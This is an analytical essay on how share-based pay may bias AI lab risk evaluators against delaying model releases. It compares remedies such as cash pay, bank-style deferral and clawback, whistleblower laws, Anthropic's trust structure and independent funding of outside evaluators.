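The survey should ask about two delays of the same length, one at the employee's own lab and one at every lab. Nearly everyone will probably prefer the common delay, including those who simply distrust their competitors. If money is an important reason, the gap between the two answers should be wider among people with larger stakes and should shrink after they sell. If the gap stays the same after they sell, their pay probably isn't what makes them want to keep up with the other labs.

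## Changing how people are paid

A lab can change how it pays staff before it has survey results. Some changes are cheap enough to be worth making even if owning shares distorts people's judgment only slightly, but others are expensive or could give staff new reasons to hide problems.

### Cash for risk evaluators

The easiest change is to pay risk evaluators in cash instead of shares, which AI safety researchers have been debating since 2024. An evaluator who owns no shares doesn't lose money when a warning lowers the share price, and so has less reason to decide that a worrying result is harmless. No frontier lab has published a test of the idea. The experiments on self-serving bias give it some support. Telling people about the bias didn't reduce it, so removing the financial interest may work better.

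A lab can easily replace future share grants with salary, but shares that evaluators already own or are waiting for are harder to deal with. The lab could require evaluators to sell their vested shares, and turn unvested ones into a fixed sum payable on the original dates. British banking has a precedent for converting unvested shares. The Bank of England's *Remuneration* (2025), which sets out how regulators expect banks to follow the UK's pay rules, lets a bank ask to convert a banker's unvested shares into cash when the banker takes a senior public job in financial policy or regulation. Regulators would agree only in "wholly exceptional cases", and the banker must wait just as long for the money.

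Once a lab's shares are publicly traded, evaluators could use their salaries to buy them. The European Union's *Directive 2013/36/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) requires bankers to promise not to use private hedges to escape the risks built into their pay. Evaluators would have to promise the opposite, that they won't recreate the financial exposure to the lab that their employer has removed.

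One objection is that labs pay in shares because they are short of cash. In 2024, a participant in the debate estimated that replacing the equity of 1,000 mid-level staff would cost a large lab about $600 million a year. But a lab has far fewer than 1,000 evaluators. If Anthropic employed 200 and gave each $650,000 a year in equity, replacing that equity with cash would cost an extra $130 million a year, or about 0.3% of its revenue at the rate it reported for nine months of 2026. The company would also issue fewer new shares, so existing shareholders would be diluted less.

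Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. If the lab includes only the people who run the tests, a manager with $20 million of stock can still overrule them. If it includes everyone with influence over a release, the cost rises and people must switch pay plans whenever they change teams. Banks face the same problem with "material risk takers", the staff whose decisions could endanger the bank. The Bank of England expects banks to include anyone who can approve or veto large loans or trades, and to record why they left a person out. A lab could list everyone who can approve, delay or stop a training run or a release.

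Another objection is that evaluators paid in cash instead of shares would have less influence. Colleagues may take a warning more seriously when the person giving it also stands to lose money, and they may see a separately paid group as outsiders. Managers in a well-run lab would judge a warning by its evidence, but not every lab is well run. For example, if evaluators with shares reported 80 of every 100 serious faults and managers acted on 70% of the reports, the lab would deal with 56 faults. If evaluators paid in cash reported 95 and managers acted on 60%, it would deal with 57. Nobody has measured how often managers act on reports from either group, so the objection could be right at a particular lab. People outside the company would probably find warnings from evaluators paid in cash more believable, since many suspect that labs talk about danger to advertise how powerful their products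 are.

AI labs can pay evaluators in cash without paying them less. The Financial Stability Forum's *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009), which international regulators wrote after the financial crisis, call for banks to pay risk staff independently of the businesses they oversee. The principles also warn that low pay can reduce the quality of those staff and undermine their authority. At an AI lab, paying much less for safety work would push researchers who care about both safety and money toward making models more capable.

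The bank principle keeps a risk manager's pay independent of the trading desk, but not of the bank's share price. UK banks must pay at least half of a material risk taker's bonus in shares or similar instruments, and this can apply to senior risk staff. The rule exists because regulators want bankers to care whether the bank survives. That makes less sense for AI evaluators, because the worst harm from a model could fall on people who own no shares in the lab. Paying evaluators only in cash would therefore go further than the banking rules.

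Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years writing about AI risk, had to decide whether to accept equity when he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he said he would try to stay financially comfortable with leaving the company or seeing its shares lose value, but recognized "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A critic asked why he felt comfortable taking equity. He replied that the conflict of interest was real, but that the money was too much to turn down casually, since it would let him give more away, help his family and choose his future work freely. He planned to accept the shares for now and reconsider if his role or the situation changed.

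Carlsmith's plan is reasonable, but if he gains more influence as the company grows, his shares will probably be worth more too, so giving them up may be hardest when it matters most. He also pointed out that a cash salary can make people reluctant to annoy their employer.

Another Anthropic employee said in the same discussion that they had hardly ever thought about their equity when arguing for measures that would cost the company money. They thought their friends and colleagues influenced them far more. People in the bias experiments also believed they were being fair, so not noticing a bias is weak evidence of not having one. But the employee may be right that friends and colleagues matter more, and if so, cash pay would remove only a small part of the bias.

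### Deferral and clawback

Deferral means paying part of an award years later. Lab equity is already somewhat similar because it vests over several years, but staff who stay normally receive it even if their work turns out to have done harm. Bank rules let the employer cancel a deferred bonus before it vests (malus) or demand the money back afterward (clawback).

| | UK | EU directive, as it stood at the end of 2020 |
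|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus deferred | At least 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest | At least 40%, or 60% if the bonus is particularly large |
| Minimum deferral | 4 years | 4 to 5 years, and at least 5 for senior managers of significant banks |
| Taking pay back | Clawback for at least 7 years, extendable to 10 for senior managers | Up to the whole bonus, with no fixed number of years |

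A larger UK bank that awards a £1 million bonus to one of its better-paid material risk takers must defer at least £468,000. In October 2025, the UK weakened its rules by reducing the minimum deferral period for senior managers from seven years to four. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) justifies the choice of four years by noting that, in recent years, banks had discovered about 70% of the bad outcomes of risky decisions within four years, but less than half within three.

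The US has no comparable rule. In 2010, Congress told six agencies to write one jointly by April 2011. They still hadn't in early 2026, according to updates to *Bank Regulation* (2025), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the six, had withdrawn a proposed version. Nasdaq makes listed companies recover some executive pay after they correct false accounts. That rule doesn't cover shares that vest simply with time, or pay earned by releasing a dangerous product.

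Some evidence suggests that the bank rules work. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) cites a study by Kleymenova and Tuna, which found that UK banks contributed less to the risk of a wider financial crisis after the country introduced its pay code. In a laboratory experiment with 253 people, Harris, Tanaka and Soane found that malus made participants take less risk with investments, but the effect was much weaker when bonuses depended on doing better than their peers. Lab shares also reward beating rivals, so malus might achieve less at a lab than at a bank.

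Banks also found ways to soften the effect of the rules. In 2016, the UK lengthened the minimum deferral for some senior bankers from three years to five or seven. At six large banks, Sakalauskaite and Harris compared these bankers with colleagues whose minimum stayed the same. Total pay rose more for the bankers who had to wait longer, which suggests that banks compensated them for the delay. Banks had been deferring slightly more of these bonuses than the law required, and they cut this extra amount by nearly half. The study couldn't rule out other causes, such as promotions in the same year.

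The Bank of England expects banks to consider cutting the bonuses of people who knew, or should have known, about a serious failure and didn't do enough to report or fix it. This may be the most useful part of the UK system for an AI lab. A lab could take back deferred pay from an evaluator who hid a test result, and promise never to take it back for a false alarm raised in good faith.

The deferred pay that a lab can claw back has to be large. Suppose reporting a fault would reduce the value of an evaluator's shares by $300,000, and the lab can claw back $1 million of deferred pay if it discovers that the evaluator kept silent. An evaluator who cares only about money will report the fault only if they think the chance of discovery is more than 30%. If they have no shares, even a small chance is enough. Clawback therefore works better when the lab has replaced the evaluator's equity with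 cash.

Deferral may also have little effect on staff who expect AGI soon. Someone who thinks a dollar is worth five times as much before AGI as after it, and expects AGI before the money arrives, would value $1 million of deferred pay at $200,000 today. The threat of losing it couldn't outweigh a $300,000 loss on their shares, even if the lab were certain to find out. Like legal liability, clawback does nothing about the risk of extinction.

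Clawback can also make existing problems worse. Deferring pay in shares ties staff to the share price for longer. A company that can take money back could also use this power against critics, as former OpenAI staff feared when they read their exit papers. A lab should therefore list the grounds for clawback in advance and let people outside management decide each case. The employee should be able to answer the accusation, as UK regulators expect at banks.

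Rivals could weaken the system by replacing any pay an employee forfeits. UK bank rules deal with this by applying malus and clawback to awards that replace pay lost from a previous job. A single AI lab can't make its rivals do the same.

### Bonuses for safety

A lab could instead reward safety directly, for instance by paying managers a bonus if their models cause no serious incidents. Such a bonus gives managers a reason to want careful testing, but also a reason to avoid hearing about the incidents that testing finds.

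Tying pay to safety measures can go badly wrong, as it did in the oil industry. In 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, nine of whom worked for the rig's owner, Transocean. The company told shareholders that it had had its best year for safety by its own statistical measures, and paid its executives safety bonuses. After public criticism, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families. Transocean's measures produced a good score even though they took into account how severe accidents could have been, as well as how often they happened. An AI lab that based bonuses on counts of offensive answers or minor security faults could make the same mistake, because fixing many small faults is weak evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely.

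Bonuses for avoiding serious incidents can reward staff for hiding them. If each member of a ten-person team will receive $50,000 for a year without a serious incident, the team loses $500,000 when someone reports one, and that person may become very unpopular. Managers could also relabel a serious incident as minor without hiding anything.

In 2024, Microsoft linked part of its senior leaders' pay to security after hackers broke into US officials' email accounts. That made security more important to executives who might otherwise have concentrated on new products. It is unclear whether the pay change reduced break-ins, because the company changed many other things at the same time.

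The US Government Accountability Office examined executive pay at three US banks that failed in early 2023 and at eight similar banks. All the pay packages had features intended to discourage excessive risk, and most of the banks set goals such as prudent risk management. The failed banks' packages looked much like the others, and one bank paid bonuses on the day it failed. Risk-management goals evidently don't prevent bank failures by themselves, but three failures are too few to show whether the goals helped a little.

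In a more encouraging experiment, Harris and colleagues found that people competing for bonuses took less risk when nobody could receive one unless their team avoided a loss. A lab could copy this by making every executive's bonus depend on the lab passing external safety tests. The testers would have to be independent, and the executives shouldn't be able to choose which tests counted.

It is safer to pay evaluators for the quality of their work than for favorable results. A lab could pay them for completing their planned tests and for finding faults that other people can reproduce. Paying for each fault would encourage trivial reports, so reviewers would have to judge how serious each fault was. Someone in the debate about cash pay suggested paying evaluators nothing until events proved them right, then giving them a huge prize. But few people could afford to wait, and those without savings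 might take money from someone else with an interest in the results.

A lab could also pay evaluators for accurate predictions. Before outside testers examine a model, the evaluator states the probability p that they will find a serious fault. The bonus is

B × (1 − (p − x)²),

where B is the maximum bonus and x is 1 if the testers find a fault and 0 if they don't. An evaluator maximizes their average bonus by giving their honest estimate. With B at $100,000, someone who thinks the chance is 20% and says so will earn $84,000 on average. If they say 5% to please their manager, they will earn $81,750.

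The reward for honesty in this example is only $2,250, so it would do little to sway an evaluator who could lose $300,000 on their shares. It could help with evaluators paid in cash, mainly by creating a record of whose judgment has been good. But the outside testers might miss the same faults, and the record would provide little evidence of how well someone judges the risk of disasters too rare to test for.

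### Limits on how much people can gain

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped the profits that investors and staff could receive. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return no more than $1 billion. Anything above the caps would go to OpenAI's nonprofit. The caps were meant to stop a few people from collecting nearly all the wealth if AGI turned out to be enormously valuable.

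A cap can also weaken the reason to race. In the two-lab game, an employee who stood to gain more than about $5.9 million from winning wanted their lab to race against a fast rival. If the lab capped that gain at $5 million, the employee should want the lab to slow down.

The cap has to be low enough to matter. An employee whose stake is worth $4 million and capped at $5 million still loses $200,000 when the shares fall by 5%. If the shares were worth $8 million without the cap, the employee would lose nothing from a 5% fall, because they would still receive $5 million. OpenAI's early caps were so high that they gave staff and investors little reason to change their behavior until the company was extraordinarily profitable.

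OpenAI removed the caps in its October 2025 restructuring. Altman had said that they made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong competitors. Some of its investors' money also depended on the change. OpenAI therefore removed the caps partly because of competition, which the caps might have eased. A cap that the company can remove when it needs money won't do much to reassure the public.

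The evidence from banks concerns a different kind of cap, which limited bonuses to one or two times a banker's fixed pay. *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2018) reports an early experiment in which caps reduced risk-taking. The later experiment with 253 people found a much weaker effect when participants were competing with each other. Sakalauskaite and Harris found that when real bankers came close to the higher limit, banks raised their fixed pay about 5% faster than that of similar colleagues, with no significant slowdown in total pay growth.

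The UK scrapped its cap on bankers' bonuses in 2023. De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues (2026) found that this didn't raise the risk of rare, very large losses, but banks borrowed more relative to their own funds and their shares became more sensitive to the wider market. Senior managers' pay rose sharply because banks were competing harder for staff. A lab that capped its staff's equity when its rivals didn't would face the same competition and might have to offer higher salaries to compensate.

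Another suggestion is equity that pays out only if AI safely makes the world much better. Somebody would have to decide whether this had happened, probably after years of argument. Such equity would discourage staff from causing a disaster that people survived, but it would give them no extra financial reason to avoid extinction, because extinction would make ordinary shares worthless too.

### Selling shares or pledging them

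A lab could reduce its staff's exposure without reducing their pay by selling their shares as soon as they vest and putting the money into a broad fund. Someone with $6 million in the fund would lose very little if their own lab delayed a model. Scheduling the sales in advance would also prevent insider trading. But staff would miss any later rise in the share price, and they would still want to protect the value of their unvested shares. Some newly rich staff might leave, including evaluators the lab needs.

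Other staff promise to give their shares away. Anthropic has encouraged this by matching donations of equity. According to an employee, the company would donate three dollars for every dollar given by relatively early staff, on up to half their equity, and one dollar for every dollar given by later staff, on up to a quarter of theirs.

A pledge reduces what the employee can gain personally, but it may not reduce how much they want the share price to rise. Suppose an early employee with $6 million of stock pledges half, and Anthropic adds $9 million of its own shares to the donation. If the price falls by 5%, the employee loses $150,000 instead of $300,000, but the charities lose $600,000. An employee who values a dollar for charity as highly as a dollar of their own would count this as a $750,000 loss. The pledge makes the employee care less about the share price only if they value a dollar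 for charity at less than 25 cents of their own money.

Anyone who cares that much about charity should care far more about the 8 billion people a catastrophe would kill. But their charitable plans could still bias how they judge the risk, because wanting to fund malaria nets is a more comfortable reason to believe a model is safe than wanting to buy a yacht. One Anthropic employee noted that their own pledge hardly changed this, because colleagues would be giving far larger sums to similar causes anyway.

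The seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth, which Fore reports, has the same drawback. If a founder with $19.9 billion of stock keeps the pledge, a 5% fall in the price will cost the founder about $200 million and the recipients about $800 million. A founder can also change their mind unless the pledge is legally binding. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is one of the seven, and her husband has written that her pledge to give away 80% of her Anthropic equity was not legally binding.

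Staff can avoid most of this problem by transferring shares now to a charitable fund that sells them immediately. The charity then has its money, so the donor no longer needs the share price to stay high. Staff can't do this with unvested shares or during a lock-up. Founders have another reason to hesitate, because their shares carry votes and selling them all would reduce their power to insist on caution as well as their financial incentive to move fast.

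### Hiring people who care less about money

Anthropic tries to find out what candidates care about before it hires them. Its question about the stock falling to zero is part of a culture interview conducted by an employee nominated for the task. Candidates also describe a moral dilemma they have faced.

Mills found that applicants remembered the question differently. Some remembered being asked about a stock crash, and others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. A former employee said that Anthropic suggests questions to interviewers without fully scripting them, which could explain the difference. Two former employees said the question was not previously part of the process, while posts on an anonymous forum suggest that candidates were hearing it in 2025.

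Candidates can easily guess the answer Anthropic wants, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching. Suppose 300 of 1,000 candidates care mainly about money. If interviewers reject half of the 300 and wrongly reject 10% of the others, the share who care mainly about money falls from 30% of candidates to 19% of those who pass. If coaching means interviewers reject only a fifth of the 300, the share falls only to 28%.

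Asking this question may also penalize honest candidates. The forum writer who admitted they wouldn't be happy with worthless stock thought the interviewer disliked the answer. A candidate who felt the same and lied might have done better. A lab needs evaluators who will tell managers unwelcome things, so it should be careful about rejecting people for giving unwelcome answers in an interview.

Offering people a choice would reveal more than asking how they feel. A lab could let each new evaluator choose between shares and a somewhat smaller amount of cash. It would make the offer after deciding whom to hire, so that nobody chose cash just to get the job. People who chose cash might be cautious with money rather than especially committed to safety, but they would still have less to lose from a delay. Careful hiring can't replace changing how people are paid, because someone who joined for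 good reasons may think differently after their shares have made them rich.

### Redesigning a $1 million package

Consider a risk evaluator who earns $350,000 a year in salary and $650,000 a year in equity. The equity comes from $2.6 million of restricted stock units that the lab granted two years ago and that vest over four years. Half have vested, and the evaluator has kept those shares. For simplicity, suppose the share price hasn't changed.

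The evaluator now finds a fault that would delay the lab's next model by six months while its rivals keep going. In the earlier example, a lab that waited a year alone went from 50% to 35% of the market and lost about 36% of its value. If a six-month delay loses the lab half as much market share, its value falls by about 19%. We round this to 20%, so the evaluator would lose $520,000.

The lab could instead pay the evaluator $650,000 in salary, $250,000 in cash deferred for four years and $100,000 for the quality of their testing. The table compares two evaluators who have each spent two years on one of these packages:

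| Part of the package | Original | Loss from the delay | Redesigned | Loss from the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $350,000 | None | $650,000 | None |
| Equity | $650,000 a year | $520,000 | None | None |
| Deferred cash | None | None | $250,000 a year | About $5,000 |
| Testing bonus | None | None | $100,000 | None |
| Total | $1 million | $520,000 | $1 million | About $5,000 |

The $5,000 loss remains because the lab owes the second evaluator $500,000 in deferred cash, and I assume the delay adds one percentage point to the chance that the lab goes bankrupt and pays nothing. The lab could remove this loss by putting the money in a protected account.

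If both evaluators value their own lives at $12 million and care only about themselves, the one with shares should support the delay only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than 4.3 percentage points. For the one paid in cash, the threshold is about 0.04 points, or 1 in 2,400.

If a lab changed only future pay, its existing evaluators would keep their old shares and still lose $520,000 from the delay. To remove that loss, the lab would have to convert the unvested half into a fixed $1.3 million, paid on the same dates, and have evaluators sell the vested half. Doing only one would still leave them with $260,000 to lose.

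Some evaluators would see the new package as a pay cut, because someone who expects the shares to double would value $650,000 in equity at $1.3 million. The lab could add 30% to the cash that replaces the equity, which would cost another $39 million a year for 200 evaluators. It could also link the deferred cash to a broad stock market fund so that it grew over time. A fund that held only shares in rival labs would be a mistake, because evaluators would profit when their own lab fell behind and might therefore raise false alarms.

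If the head of the model team decides who gets the $100,000 bonus, evaluators will have a new reason to please the person whose work they are checking. The Bank of England warns that business managers shouldn't have undue influence over the pay of risk staff, especially when those staff work on the managers' own teams. At an AI lab, a board committee could set the bonus with advice from outside testers.

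The lab should take back deferred cash only for hiding results or similar misconduct, and an evaluator who resigns or loses their job should keep it. Under the original package, a fired evaluator would lose $1.3 million in unvested shares. Under the new one, they would keep the $500,000 they had already earned. But they would lose their salary and all future awards under either package, so an evaluator who expected to be fired for insisting on the delay would still have a strong financial reason to stay quiet.

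## Protecting staff who speak and giving decisions to people without a stake

An evaluator on a cash-only package can still lose their job for insisting on a delay. Whistleblower laws reduce that risk by making an employer pay if it punishes someone for giving a warning. A lab can also let people who gain nothing from hurrying decide whether to delay, so that less depends on whether staff are willing to object.

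### What the whistleblower laws cover

California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's whistleblower directive dates from 2019 and has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. The third measure, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, is still a bill. Senators from both parties introduced it in May 2025, and 22 groups have endorsed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a summary from June 2026, shows no action since the bill went to committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

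| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can act on the problem | Their employer, regulators and, in some cases, the public | Regulators, Congress, and managers or colleagues who can act on the problem |
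| Lawful but dangerous conduct | Covered if it poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe | Covered only if it defeats the purpose of EU rules | Covered if the company fails to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |
| What they can recover | Legal fees and temporary court orders, with no formula for damages | Full compensation under national law | Their job, double back pay, damages and legal fees |
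| Unvested equity | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

SB 53 protects the fewest people. An engineer who trains models and overhears that a colleague skipped a safety test may not qualify, because managing safety risks isn't the engineer's job. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a suspected legal violation, but not a danger that broke no law.

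That gap matters because few laws limit how dangerous an AI model may be. SB 53 covers lawful conduct only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in particular ways such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The federal bill sets no minimum level of harm, but a court would have to decide whether a danger was "substantial and specific". It would probably accept an alarming test result, but not a general fear that racing between labs will end badly.

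Jacob Coxon's warnings about Anthropic and its rivals were closer to the general fear. He also resigned before the company could dismiss him, and he told the public. Neither American measure protects public disclosures. The EU protects some, for example when a regulator has ignored a report or the danger is imminent. But national courts enforce the EU rules, so the rules mainly help people who work in the EU, and most frontier researchers work in California or London. British law protects reports that somebody's health or safety is in danger, even if the employer has done nothing illegal, and it doesn't cap compensation for people dismissed for making them.

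Under all three measures, a lab can't use a contract to stop a protected report. An exit agreement like OpenAI's old one could therefore no longer keep a qualifying employee from going to the authorities, but it might still keep them from talking to a journalist.

### An evaluator dismissed a month before vesting

American courts have sometimes counted lost stock options as lost pay in other employment cases, so a dismissed whistleblower might recover unvested equity.

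Suppose a risk evaluator in San Francisco has a $350,000 salary and a $4 million grant that vests over four years with a one-year cliff. In their tenth month at the lab, they discover that it skipped a test of whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. They tell their manager and the state attorney general. The lab fires them at the end of their eleventh month, a month before the first $1 million vests.

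SB 53 covers the evaluator. Skipping the test may have been illegal, because the law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the framework didn't include this test, the evaluator would need reasonable cause to believe that the lab was creating a specific and substantial danger, which is harder to show without the test's results.

The evaluator must then show that the report contributed to the dismissal. If they do, the lab has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. It might point to a bad performance review or accuse the evaluator of mishandling confidential information.

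SB 53 also lets the evaluator ask a court for a temporary order, which could give them their job back while the case continues. The first $1 million can vest on time if the court acts within the month, but if it takes six weeks, the evaluator will probably have to claim the shares as well as the job.

Now suppose Congress has passed the federal bill. The evaluator finds a new job after six months, at the same salary but with no equity, and wins the case two years after the dismissal. By then they have lost $175,000 in salary and about $2.9 million in shares that would have vested, assuming the share price hasn't changed. Their award depends on how the court treats the shares:

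| Treatment of the lost shares | Award for lost pay and shares |
|---|---|
| The court ignores them | $350,000 |
| The court adds their value once, as damages | About $3.3 million |
| The court counts them as back pay and doubles them | About $6.2 million |

With a 50% chance of winning, the evaluator would recover an average of $3.1 million if the court doubled the shares, which would equal their total loss by then. If the court ignored the shares, the average would be only $175,000. The evaluator would also have to file within 90 days, because the bill sends complaints to the Department of Labor under the procedure for airline whistleblowers.

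Congress could remove the uncertainty by adding unvested equity to the definition of back pay. A lab could offer similar protection sooner by promising that if it dismisses an employee within a year of their filing a safety report, their shares will keep vesting into a protected account until an independent arbitrator decides the case. Some employees who expected to be fired for bad work would file a report to keep their shares, so the arbitrator would need the power to return the shares to the company.

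Even full compensation only puts the employee back where they would have been. The selfish employee in the earlier calculation should risk no more than $9,000 to object, and the time and worry of a two-year lawsuit could easily be worse than losing that much. Whistleblower laws mainly help people who already want to speak but can't risk financial ruin.

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report problems internally, and to pass the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. How much this helps depends on who the directors are.

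### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic intends its trustees to be financially disinterested, so they shouldn't gain when the share price rises. The company has five classes of stock, three of which carry votes but no money:

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff and founders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
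| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The founders' 50.1% of the votes settles most questions that go to shareholders, including the election of three directors but not the trust's four. A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast those votes, so any four of them control the whole block (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

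Founders can lose their part in this vote if they leave Anthropic or sell too many shares, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). But Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and still keep their part in the vote. Founders can therefore give up most of their financial interest in moving quickly without losing their power to insist on caution. A founder who gave away 98% would still own about $400 million of stock at the offer price.

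The employees' Class E shares matter most when the founders disagree with the trust. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes these shares as carrying votes on "specified protections". If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, the founders cannot do so alone. Someone assessing the trust should check the company's charter for how large a majority of the employees' votes this takes and which decisions the two groups can reverse.

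Even a very high threshold might not protect the trust. About 96% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return in 2023, a share that would meet almost any threshold short of unanimity.

Class E and F shares give their holders no money, but the people who vote them also own ordinary stock or are due to receive it. If the trust's directors ordered a long delay, the people able to overrule them would be among those with the most to lose. Staff might still back the delay, since many are worried about AI. But the trust is least secure in the kind of dispute where having no financial stake matters most.

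Older accounts describe a different override. The trust's designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could act as a check on the trustees, and that the required majority would grow over time. As recently as June, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. But loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such power in the charter in force before the listing and presumed it was in the trust's agreement, which was not public.

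### How independent the trust is in practice

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Before choosing a successor, they must notify the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, a founder, sits on that committee under an exemption from Nasdaq's independence rules, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. She therefore hears about proposed trustees in advance, although the notice requirement doesn't by itself give her a veto.

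The trust can also lose its majority on the board by failing to fill a seat. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and loops found that the trust had still not replaced him in October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie.

The trustees can elect directors who are less disinterested than they are. Anthropic's lock-up terms let directors other than the founders sell stock on the first day of trading, so directors can evidently own shares. The trust could choose directors who agree to own none, or the board could have directors with shares leave the room when it discusses a delay.

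Having no stake doesn't make someone good at judging AI. In October, the trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. A drug executive has relevant experience, being used to waiting for trial results before selling a product, but neither man could check a technical claim about a model without help.

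The trustees also have no authority over day-to-day management, as Popular AI notes. They can choose cautious directors and advise them, but they will often learn of a dangerous test result only if someone inside the company tells them. Letting evaluators contact the trustees directly would cost almost nothing, and it would help most when managers had already dismissed a warning.

### The OpenAI Foundation's large stake

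The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company and can remove them. The foundation's safety committee can stop a release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the company's directors would put its mission ahead of shareholders' returns on questions of safety and security. This requirement is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance several interests.

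But the Foundation received about 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. A 5% fall in OpenAI's value would have cost it $6.5 billion that it could have spent on medical research or other good causes. The Foundation's directors can't keep this money themselves, but they could find it hard to approve a delay that would force them to cancel some grants. The Foundation could avoid this problem by gradually selling its shares while keeping its right to appoint directors, if its agreements allowed that.

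Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board after the restructuring, so mostly the same people ran the company and checked it. Separate boards would check the company better, though the Foundation's directors would then know less about what was happening inside the labs.

Investors could also press OpenAI to weaken the arrangement. Fortune quotes an expert who wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement because its structure was making it hard to go public. Anthropic has shown that a company can go public with unusual controls, which weakens that excuse.

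### How auditors and officials avoid conflicts

Other fields rely less on choosing people of good character and more on banning particular investments. Under American securities rules, members of a company's audit team and their spouses can't own any of its shares. If a company hires one of its recent auditors as chief executive or finance chief, the auditor's old firm can't audit the company for a year.

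Federal officials may own shares, but they commit a crime if they take a substantial part in a particular matter that would affect their own finances. The ban also covers the financial interests of their spouse and of any employer they are negotiating a job with. Small holdings are exempt, usually up to $15,000 of publicly traded stock in the companies involved. Officials who have to sell shares to take a post can often put off the capital gains tax by reinvesting in a broad fund or government bonds.

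At Anthropic's offer price, $15,000 would buy 180 shares. A 5% fall would cost their owner $750, which is unlikely to affect anyone's judgment about a catastrophe. If Anthropic applied the same limit to everyone involved in a release, nearly all its senior staff would have to stand aside, including the people who understand the model best.

A lab could let staff with shares present evidence and answer questions, then have people without shares decide. Courts similarly hear from experts who may work for one side, but the judge can't own shares in that side. Paying evaluators in cash rather than shares would also help, because the people deciding would hear from at least one group inside the lab that wouldn't lose money from a delay.

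Strict rules about share ownership don't remove every conflict of interest. The company still pays its auditors, and losing a large client may hurt an auditor more than a small fall in the value of their shares. The same applies to outside evaluators of AI.

### Who pays the outside evaluators

Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company even if its rivals don't. Evaluators inside a lab can see unfinished models and talk to the people building them, so they should miss less than testers who receive a model shortly before its release. But evaluators who work inside a lab may also befriend its staff and come to think like them, even if they own no stock.

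Evaluators have a reason to please a lab that pays them and can replace them. Suppose a small testing firm earns $5 million a year from one lab and thinks a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 20 percentage points. By that estimate, the report would cost the firm $1 million a year in expected revenue. Banning the firm's staff from owning the lab's shares would not remove this incentive.

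An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a solution. Factories there had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned some factories' auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

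AI labs could pay into a similar fund, with a public body assigning the evaluators. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect was due to the source of the money. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging whether a model is dangerous, and rechecking works best when there is a correct answer to find. But a lab that couldn't choose its evaluators would at least be unable to replace a strict firm with a lenient one.

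Governments can also employ evaluators, as the UK does at its AI Security Institute. These evaluators don't have to please a customer, but a government that wants its country to lead in AI may have reasons to discourage a delay. Charities can pay evaluators too, but some AI safety donors made their money at AI companies. An evaluator whose main donor is waiting to sell Anthropic stock has a weaker version of the conflict of interest that Anthropic's staff have.

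### Where the evaluators work next

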